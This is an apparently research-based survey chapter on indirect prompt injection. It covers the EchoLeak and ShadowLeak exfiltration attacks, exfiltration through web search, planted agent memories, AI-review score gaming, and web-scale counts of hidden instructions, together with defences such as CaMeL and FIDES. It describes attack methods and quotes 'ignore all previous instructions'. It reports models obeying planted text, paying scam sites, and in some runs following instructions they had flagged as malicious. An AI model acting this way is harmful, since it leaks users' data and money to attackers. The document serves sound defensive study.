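A model may also act on material that contains no visible request. *Unvalidated Trust* tested this by giving three models a short technical heading and a very regular block of numbers, with no question or instruction. The numbers encoded a short computer routine. The test had two versions that differed only in the routine, which displayed a greeting in one and was harmful in the other.

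With the harmless version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote out the program in 75 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 44 and GPT-4o in 2. All three usually decoded the numbers, so they differed mainly in what they did after decoding. Each model also wrote out the harmful routine in some runs.

The paper attributes this behaviour to the structure of the input, but the two versions it compared had the same structure and differed only in content. A better test would present the same content in regular and irregular forms. The numbers also encoded an action, so the input arguably contained a disguised instruction.

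The experiment also differs from indirect injection because the researcher sent the numbers directly to the models as visible text. A model that receives only numbers has to guess what the sender wants. A resident's question about garden waste would give the model a task, which might make it less likely to act on a block of numbers in the council's page.

### Wording that everyone can see

Visible text can also steer a model without giving an order. Authors have placed hidden commands to AI reviewers in their papers. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead raised review scores by rewriting only the abstract. In each of five rounds, their program generated four new abstracts, had a model review the paper several times with each one, and kept the best if it improved the score. This cost about $1 per paper.

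The researchers tried three strategies on 80 rejected conference papers. One reworded the abstract without changing its meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's claims. An attack counted as a success if it raised the average score across eight reviews and the rise was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. At least one strategy succeeded on about 38 per cent of the papers. Among the successes, the average score rose by 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, and by 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini.

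Those averages leave out the papers on which the attack failed, so they overstate the gain an author could expect. Trying three strategies also makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. If none of the strategies had any effect, up to about 14 per cent of papers could still have counted as successes (1 − 0.95³). That is well below 38 per cent, so most of the effect is probably real.

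The evidence is weaker for 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, on which the researchers tried only writing a new abstract. This succeeded on four papers (20 per cent) with Gemini and one (5 per cent) with GPT 5.4 Mini. A test at the 5 per cent level would produce one success in 20 by chance.

*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a study of more than 500 preprints in which changing only the presentation raised AI review scores. It also cites research in which assertive claims of novelty generally raised the scores and cautious ones lowered them, although the effects varied between models.

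### Whether to call it prompt injection

Sabr Research's *Stealth Content Injection in LLMs* (2026) argues that "indirect prompt injection" should refer only to planted instructions. It uses "stealth content injection" for hidden material that changes a model's judgement while leaving the user's task intact. In its examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a CV, a financial report and a legal memo more favourably when hidden text was added. *ResumeShield* also describes the attack as a hidden instruction that the model obeys.

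The main argument for the narrow definition is that the two problems have different causes. Only a model that obeys a planted command has treated data as an instruction, so training it to ignore commands may not protect it against an invented job. A wide definition could also cover the rewritten abstracts, which are visible and which an author is entitled to write, and hidden keywords from 2019 that were aimed at software with no prompt.

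Zhang and colleagues use the wide definition and divide prompt injection into "instruction injection" and "data injection". They classified only about 139 of the 2,030 flagged CVs as containing instructions. Prompt injection therefore appears in about 1 per cent of their collection under the wide definition and 0.07 per cent under the narrow one.

The argument for the wide definition is that the attacker, the hiding place and the harm are the same whether or not the hidden text gives an order. An order to rate a candidate highly and a false statement that the candidate is excellent may produce the same score, so an attacker can get around a definition that covers only commands by rewording the command as a statement. A company that tested only commands could also report an attack success rate of zero while its software shortlisted candidates because of hidden false claims about their past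 jobs.

The wide definition is more useful for deciding what to defend against, as long as researchers report the two kinds separately. It makes sense to count text that contains no command as an attack only if someone hid it from human readers. Otherwise, every persuasive sentence in a job application would count.

### Defences that do not need an instruction

Detectors that look for the language of an attack are of little use here, because a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100, and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to check whether the text contains an injection, found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging almost every CV.

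Visibility checks still work, including comparing the visible and extracted views. The researchers' cheaper detector looks for text that is tiny, faint or never drawn, then uses GPT-5 to judge whether each hidden passage is an attempt to manipulate the screening. Each CV takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent. Judging intent is easier for CVs than for most documents, because a hidden list of skills has few innocent explanations.

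Training or prompting a model to look for manipulation also helps, but has a drawback. Mu and colleagues trained a model to point out unrelated instructions in ordinary text, and separately tried adding a rule to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat.

| Hidden content | No defence | Training | Training and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 30.6% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Invented experience | 41.1% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
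| Keywords | 16.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |

The training made invented experience less effective even though its examples contained only instructions, perhaps because the model learned to notice material that seemed out of place. But with both defences, the model accepted 26.8 per cent of honest candidates, down from 46.2 per cent, so an employer would lose about four in ten of the honest applicants it would otherwise have considered.

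An assistant can also tell the user where its information came from. Claude's note about the sixth problem gave the user a reason to check the file and discard the extra answer. If the council's assistant quoted the sentence behind its answer, the resident could search the page for that sentence and not find it.

None of this would catch a rewritten abstract, because the text is visible and the quotation would match. Li and colleagues recommend careful human oversight of AI reviews. The person overseeing would have to read the paper's methods and results as well as the review.

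## How hidden content comes to direct an agent's actions

When an assistant gives the council's resident a wrong price, she can check it before acting. An agent acts on its own output, so a hidden sentence can lead it to skip a payment or send an email before she reads that output.

### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, divide an agent into a model, a set of tools and a planner. The planner is ordinary code that receives the latest message and decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. The simplest planner sends the model everything so far and makes whatever tool call the model requests. Suppose the resident asks such an agent to sign her up for garden-waste collection and pay the fee:

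1. The planner sends the model her request and a list of tools.
2. The model requests the council's page.
3. The program fetches the page and adds the extracted text, including any hidden text, to the sequence.
4. The model reads the longer sequence and chooses the next tool and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs, such as an amount or a recipient.
5. The program makes the call and adds the result. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the model writes a reply to the resident.

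In step 2, the model's input contains only text from the company and the resident. From step 4 on, it also contains text from the page. That text stays in the sequence, so a sentence from the first page can still affect the tenth tool call.

Planted text can change which tools the agent calls and in what order (its control flow), or what it passes to them (its data flow).

| Hidden text in the council's page | Effect on the agent | What changes |
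|---|---|---|
| A statement that there is no charge | It never calls the payment tool | control flow |
| An order to search the resident's inbox | It makes a call that the job does not need | control flow |
| A false account number | It pays the right amount to the wrong person | data flow |

The example in the first row changes the control flow without giving a command. The third resembles payment scams that researchers have found on live sites. The agent in the role-confusion experiment was asked only to summarise a page, so its control flow had changed when it sent a file of passwords to an outside server.

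### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The resident's agent has all three if it can read her email, open the council's page, and fetch other pages.

The third condition is easy to overlook because a web address can contain data. Any tool that requests a page or loads a picture can therefore send information to whoever runs the site, and so can a link that the user clicks. An email account alone can meet all three conditions, since it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and sends mail. Willison gives another example, GitHub's connector, through which an agent copied private code into a public repository.

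Willison lists 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The companies fixed most of them promptly, usually by closing the route that let data out. Users who connect tools from several suppliers have nobody to do this for them, because each tool may be safe until it is combined with the others. He advises these users to avoid the combination altogether.

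The conditions apply only to data theft. An agent with no private data could still delete a file or pay the wrong person, and one that cannot send anything out could still report the wrong price.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions in early 2025. It answered employees' questions using their email, files and chats, and anyone outside the company could email an employee. It was less obvious how data could leave the company, because Copilot could not send email itself.

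*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a vulnerability that the security team Aim Labs found in Copilot. The team emailed hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, the instructions led it to put sensitive information into the address of a picture in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the picture, which sent the information out. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

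Several boundaries should have prevented this:

| Boundary | Intended protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | keep injections away from the model | the email read like a request to an employee and never mentioned AI |
| Separation of outside email from company data | none in place | the model received both in one context |
| Filter on Copilot's answers | remove links to outside sites | it missed some ways of writing a link |
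| Browser's list of approved sites | block pictures from unknown sites | an approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |

Comparing the email's extracted text with its appearance would not have exposed the instructions, because they were disguised by their wording. They were hidden mainly in the sense that the employee had no reason to look. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

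Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data from elsewhere in its context. He compares it to a program with few permissions using those of a more powerful program. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way when it overwrote the billing file.

Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

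Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That is hard to accept given Willison's list. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used AI product that required no specific action by the user.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to Gmail and the web. An email contained visually hidden instructions that told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the outgoing request might never appear in the user's browser or her employer's security logs.

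### Theft through a search tool

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured how often different models would complete a theft of this kind. Their agent could fetch web pages and search a company's internal documents, one of which held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. A user asked it to summarise a blog post about artificial intelligence. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to look up the secret and request a web address that contained it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the secret reached their server.

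The agent had only two tools but met all three of Willison's conditions, because the web tool both brought in the hidden text and sent out the secret. A company that thought of web search only as a way to read information might not have restricted it.

The researchers wrote 89 attacks and tried each in its original form and 11 altered ones, making 1,068 attempts on each of 28 models. Grok 4 sent the secret in 72.4 per cent of attempts. The next highest rates were 29.1 per cent for Mercury and 28.3 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Half of the models sent it in 1.4 per cent of attempts or fewer, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never sent it.

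Model size had no clear effect. Among the Hermes 4 models, the version with 70 billion parameters sent the secret in 6.0 per cent of attempts and the one with about 405 billion in 0.1 per cent. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model sent it far more often than the smaller one (28.3 and 8.2 per cent). Rall and colleagues think that training matters more, and credit OpenAI's low rates to training on the instruction hierarchy. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of this training from the effects of other differences between companies' models.

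Rewording or encoding the attacks generally made them less successful. The original versions worked just over 12 per cent of the time, and versions in binary code never did. Rall and colleagues ran each attack only once per model. They also sent the agent straight to the malicious page, so the rates don't account for the chance that it would find the page through an ordinary search. A rate of zero may also mean that a small model could not complete all the steps. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. In this study gpt-oss-20b sent the secret in only 1.0 per cent of attempts, but it was far more vulnerable in the role-confusion research.

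### Planted memories

In these attacks, the planted text affects the model only while it is in the context window. If the assistant has a memory, the effect can last into later conversations, because the assistant stores facts about its user and adds them to the context when they seem relevant. Suppose the council's page leads it to store a note that the resident is exempt from the garden-waste charge. When she asks it to renew her subscription next spring, it skips the payment, even if the council has removed the planted text by then.

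Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide this attack into three stages. The assistant must store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. If w is the chance of the first, r the chance of the second given the first, and u the chance of the third given both, the attack succeeds with probability

w × r × u

The researchers used an automated search to write a reusable attack text, then placed it in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They tested 500 false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs or persona, and another 200 false memories intended to change an agent's actions. For the later stages, they sampled 200 of each kind and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were related in topic to the planted memory and half were not.

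The table gives the results for agent actions. Another language model judged whether the assistant had stored the intended memory and whether its later behaviour reflected that memory.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, related request | Used, related request | Used, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |
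| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which the false memory had reached the model's context. The researchers supplied the false memories themselves at this stage so that they could test every model on the same number of cases. Claude's 60 per cent therefore applies only once a false memory is in place, and Claude rarely stored one.

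The attack worked better when the user's request was related to the memory. The system retrieved the memory for at least 94 per cent of related requests but no more than 18 per cent of unrelated ones, and the model was far more likely to use a retrieved memory when the request was related. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that such a memory looks like helpful background, so a model can act on it while appearing to do what the user asked.

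When all three stages were run together and the request was related, the attack on agent actions succeeded in 3.0 to 66.0 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The attack on preferences and beliefs succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent. With unrelated requests, neither attack succeeded in more than 5 per cent of cases.

The researchers then tested some previously successful attacks on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but attacks chosen for their earlier success can't show how often a new one would work. The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers copied the way Claude or Gemini presents documents and memory tools.

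For several models, the most effective prompt-based defence was a set of automatically refined instructions about what not to store. On Kimi-K2.6, it reduced the storage rate for preferences and beliefs from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, the rate rose to 64.6 per cent. Claude and Gemini stored almost nothing under the same defence, even against the adapted attack.

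A stored memory also gets past checks for hidden text. A program that compares a page with its extracted text must run when the assistant first reads the page, because neither is available to compare in the next conversation. Unless the system recorded where the memory came from, the model receives it as a fact about the user.

### Choosing the steps before reading the data

Microsoft advises developers to assume, when designing systems, that some injections will succeed. The aim is to limit what a misled model can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by choosing the agent's steps before any untrusted text reaches the model that plans them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's three parts: a planning model that writes a short program, a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools, and an interpreter that runs the program and calls the tools.

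Suppose the resident asks CaMeL to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to her sister Priya. One of the emails contains white text that tells any assistant to send her bank statements to a stranger. The planning model receives only her request and the list of tools, and writes something like this:

```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
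send_email(to=PRIYA, body=summary)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails under the name `emails`. It also records where each value came from and who may read it. The planning model never receives the text of the emails.

In the second line, the quarantined model reads the emails, including the white text. It may well follow the instructions in that text, but it can only return words, which the interpreter stores as `summary`. The program has no line that searches for bank statements or writes to a stranger, and the white text cannot add one.

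Before the third line, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny". Here the recipient came from the resident's own request. If she had asked CaMeL to use the address in Priya's latest email, an attacker who had altered that email could have redirected the summary without changing any of the steps. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models, had no protection against this. CaMeL's policy can deny the call because the record shows that the address came from an email, or that the address's owner may not read the summary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what these checks block.

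### Labels and noninterference

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, an older method in computer security that attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data can go. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses one label for integrity and another for confidentiality.

The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If the three emails have the reader lists S₁, S₂ and S₃, only people on all three may read a summary of them, and the agent may send it to a group of recipients R only if

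R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

Suppose Priya and the resident may both read the first two emails, but only the resident and her doctor may read the third. Only the resident may read all three, so the rule blocks the message she asked the agent to send to Priya. A designer can relax the rule when only trusted text led to the call, on the assumption that the user meant to share the information.

The property that such systems ideally aim for is noninterference. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in what is secret, and write =_L for "the same in everything public". A system P has noninterference if

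d₁ =_L d₂ implies P(d₁) =_L P(d₂)

A person who sees only the public results then learns nothing about the secrets. The same idea applies to injection, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". Two inboxes that differ only in their untrusted text should lead the agent to take the same consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for an agent because, in practice, it would forbid almost any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret. They prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which applies the same condition to each sequence of tool calls separately. Secret data must not change the public results of a given sequence, but it may affect which sequence the agent follows. If an agent messages Priya only when the inbox contains a hospital letter, she can learn about the letter even from a blank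 message.

FIDES lets the model choose its steps as it goes, unlike CaMeL's planning model, which writes the program in advance. To keep the model's context trusted, FIDES replaces each untrusted result with a variable name, much as CaMeL does. This does not work for tasks whose next step depends on the content of a result. For example, a user may ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and return only "yes" or "no". An attacker can then falsify the answer but cannot use it to deliver an instruction. If the quarantined model chooses from a list of n actions, the attacker can influence up to log₂ n bits, or three bits for a list of eight.

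### Restricted tools and user confirmation

A simpler measure is to remove tools that a job does not need. Microsoft suggests assuming that an agent can do by mistake, or for an attacker, anything it can do for its user. In a defence called the tool filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any data, and the program removes the rest. This would protect an agent that only had to summarise the resident's emails, but it would leave the email tool in place for the message to Priya.

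Labels allow finer restrictions. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers. Its example is an agent that sorts problem reports on GitHub, where anyone can post one. The developer sets the tools to block the agent from writing files after it has read untrusted text, and from posting comments after it has read private data. An injected report might still cause the model to open a file of passwords, but the program would block the comment that published them.

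The developer can have the program ask the user about a blocked call instead of refusing it. The request names the tool and the label that caused the block. This lets legitimate work continue, but Costa and colleagues warn that users tire of such requests and that attackers can trick users into approving them. A resident who has approved 30 harmless emails may not read the next request closely.

The protection also depends on correct labels. In this release, the program treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that retrieves memories, the program would trust a memory planted by a web page. The opposite error is also common, because one untrusted report makes the rest of the run untrusted, including unrelated steps.

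### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to measure many of the attack success rates for trained models, also measures how much useful work a defence prevents. It has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill, in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attack in its setting, using an attack text that assumed knowledge of the agent's tools. An attack counted as successful if the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

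The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The percentages are the shares of user tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
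| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The tool filter allowed 20 attacks. Policy checks stopped them all, even for the basic agent, so FIDES mainly helps by completing more work under those checks. The researchers report an 8 per cent improvement, which matches the difference between the averages across the four settings (50.0 and 41.9 per cent). The unprotected agent averaged 84.3 per cent, so full protection reduced completion by about 34 percentage points.

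Much of that loss occurs on tasks in which the data has to determine the next step. These make up over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks but no more than 10 per cent of the others. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model makes fewer of these errors. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41 per cent.

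Both models date from 2024, so current models may lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering, spotlighting or repeating the user's request, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *Open Challenges* says that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

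These results should hold up better against adaptive attackers than those for trained models or filters. Nasr and colleagues broke such defences by searching for wording that got past the model or filter. A policy check does not depend on the wording, so an email keeps its "untrusted" label however persuasive it is. An attacker would need to find a missing label or a harmful action that the policy allows.

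The zeros also depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded 3 successes against FIDES with policy checks and 20 against the basic agent with the same checks. Costa and colleagues examined these cases and excluded them all. In some, the benchmark counted a call that the policy had blocked. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the agent's text without altering its steps or leaking private data.

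### When the plan is fixed but the data is false

That last group includes the council's original hidden sentence, which can change the fee an agent reports without changing the agent's plan. In the email task, the white text could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. CaMeL would then follow the plan exactly and send Priya a blank message.

A stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted. But the real and false prices on the page have the same source and so the same label, which means a rule based on origin must accept both or reject both. If it rejects both, the agent cannot use the council's page to find out what to pay. To tell them apart, the system needs other evidence, such as a comparison with the visible page or a price from the council's own payment system.

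Asking the resident to confirm each payment would help with a false account number if she knew the right one. It would not help when a false fee of zero leads the agent to skip the payment, because the policy check and the confirmation request run only when the agent is about to call a tool.

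## Hidden instructions found on the open web

The council's page is a made-up example, but several teams have searched real websites for text aimed at language models. They found thousands of pages containing such text. Models seldom obeyed it in the largest test, and none of the teams identified a victim.

### Counting the pages

The largest search, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model over every page would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". They built this list by collecting phrases from published attacks and varying the verbs and nouns.

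The search returned 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped matches with the same wording, surroundings and location, and two reviewers judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or merely quoted one. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header without this check, reasonably assuming that ordinary headers don't contain such phrases. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

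The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, which catalogue servers connected to the internet, and confirmed another 3,312 instructions. These can't be used to estimate how common hidden instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their phrases. The combined collection has 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

There may be far fewer people behind these instructions than pages containing them. The instructions follow 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95 per cent of cases. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Almost exactly the same number of hosts sent a header called X-LLM, which suggests that one operator or one piece of software was responsible for them all.

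About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and structured data (a description of the page written for search engines). The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of these instructions were hidden, 236 were visible and 1,583 were no longer there. The rest were on pages that did not load. Low contrast was the most common way of hiding text, followed by covering it with another element and placing it outside the visible window.

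Some of the 2,703 may have been visible to people. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the usual minimum for accessible text, but many people can still read pale grey text below that ratio. Their test for text outside the window could also have counted text that visitors could reach by scrolling.

Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an instruction in that copy. This doesn't show that the practice is growing, because the researchers started from pages that had instructions in October 2025 and so left out any site that had removed its instructions before then.

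### What the site owners want

Most of these instructions did not come from outsiders. In the Common Crawl sample, the site's own operator had written 80.6 per cent of them. Contributors such as employers posting job advertisements had written 17.6 per cent, and people leaving comments 1.8 per cent. The researchers sorted the combined collection by aim, and gave some instructions more than one:

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
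|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a site, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the first group tell the model to produce rubbish, such as a list of random numbers. The researchers class this as offensive, but much of it looks like a defence against scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. One published example contains a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that any company training a model on the site gives up its own intellectual property. Since there are 2,042 hosts in total, at least 1,617 must appear in both of the first two rows.

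Site owners can use a standard file called robots.txt to turn crawlers away, but AI agents do not consistently obey it. Some owners therefore write to the model directly and forbid it to train on their work or reuse their biography. Others try to expose automated visitors. One job advertisement asks AI tools to begin any application by admitting that a bot wrote it, and tells human readers to ignore the request. A few sites ask the agent to visit a particular address and report the name of its model.

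Google found similar uses in its own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. One site directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Other instructions were harmless or meant to help. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions one to "Tweet like a bird" and another that asked AI tools to include a reminder in their summaries that people should check the facts themselves.

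These uses still fit the definition of indirect prompt injection, because the user did not ask for them. They can also harm the user. For example, someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a job application may lose the job because of a sentence they never saw. A site owner can reasonably refuse to serve a scraper, but that does not give the owner authority over someone else's assistant.

### How often models obeyed

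*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* measured compliance using 100 different instructions picked at random, along with one page containing each. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise each page in four forms, and read all 5,200 results. They counted an instruction as successful if the model followed it instead of summarising the page, which happened in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

The plain-text form had no markup. The HTML form kept tags, attributes and comments, and the raw response also included the headers. The snapshot was a condensed outline of the page as the browser rendered it. The table's last column excludes runs in which the model gave no usable answer.

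| Form of the page | Obeyed | Failed to answer | Obeyed, excluding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The three smallest models, with at most 8 billion parameters, obeyed 8.0 per cent of the time when they received plain text. The groups of larger models obeyed 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the time.

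The researchers attribute the difference between forms to structure. In plain text, a hidden order looks like any other sentence on the page. In HTML, the markup shows that the order is inside a comment or a block styled to stay off the screen, which may lead the model to treat it as separate from the article. Long pages overflowed some models' context windows, but these failures do not explain the difference, because the last column shows that plain text was still the riskiest form when those runs are left out.

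However, the forms also differed in length and in which instructions they contained. Raw HTML is much longer than plain text, so the planted instruction made up a smaller share of the input. Stripping a page to its text normally removes comments, and headers are not part of the page, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model as plain text. If so, the rate for those that did was higher than 3.9 per cent. The snapshot may also have left out some hidden text, in which case the model did not follow those instructions because it never received them. A cleaner test would put the same instruction into inputs of equal length, with and without the markup that shows it is hidden.

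The two commercial models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the planted text in 25.1 per cent of runs, compared with 4.8 per cent for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

The 1.6 per cent rate applies to pages that the researchers found by searching for well-known phrases, which developers have probably included in their models' training. The models also had no tools, so the test does not show what an agent would do after reading the same page. Owners who use such text as protection will not keep many scrapers away, because it fails about 98 times in 100.

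### Reports from companies that sell protection

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on the page, and had people check the results. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

The rise is hard to interpret because Google gives no number of cases for either month. An increase from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, unlike one from 5,000 to 6,600. The company found only a few attempts at data theft, and little sign of attackers using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work and that most were experiments or pranks. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

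Forcepoint, a security company, published ten examples from live sites in the same month. They show a wider range of aims than the totals suggest:

| Aim | Examples | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain money | a $5,000 PayPal transfer; a donation | a comment; page metadata |
| Steal an API key, which works like a password for software | 1 | a comment |
| Delete files | 1 | visible on the page |
| Open a site's administration page | 1 | a comment |
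| Make the model refuse to answer | a false copyright ban; an imitation of an Anthropic control code | a switched-off block; a comment |
| Redirect users, promote the author or alter the answer | 3 | hidden by styling |

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents these as proof that attackers are using the technique, and describes a chain of events that ends in a real-world action. But it documents no case in which an agent obeyed or anyone lost anything. Some of the ten may not be serious attacks. The copyright ban offers a poem about corn as an alternative answer, and the payload in which a page's author promotes himself includes a request to keep repeating the word "cows". The text that asks for an API key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", a term for the answer to a puzzle in a hacking competition.

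*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by Zscaler, another security company, became public in July 2026. It describes two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. The first used a fake documentation site for a Python library. In both the site's structured data and an off-screen block, the attackers wrote that a developer had to buy a $3 licence to clear an error. A buyer who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. According to SC Media, some of these asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or to download market research.

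Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money at risk. The agent paid when using 4 of the 26 models tested: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler reports one verdict per model but not how many times it ran each one. The site also displayed its payment options to human visitors, so the test doesn't show how much the hidden text contributed.

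The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. A hidden block told models to rank the fake site first and treat it as the official one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other source.

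Zscaler's post documents no financial losses from the campaigns, although it describes its results as "measurable real-world impact". Its sandbox tests measured only whether models were susceptible. The cryptocurrency address in the first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site was asking for, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier schemes. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a public incident monitor, nevertheless states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses.

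Forcepoint and Zscaler both sell products that block such pages, and both posts end by mentioning those products. Google also sells security services, as well as the models that attackers would target. These interests are a reason to be careful with the companies' claims about how dangerous the pages are, but not to doubt that the pages exist, since others can look them up.

### Hidden text in a court filing

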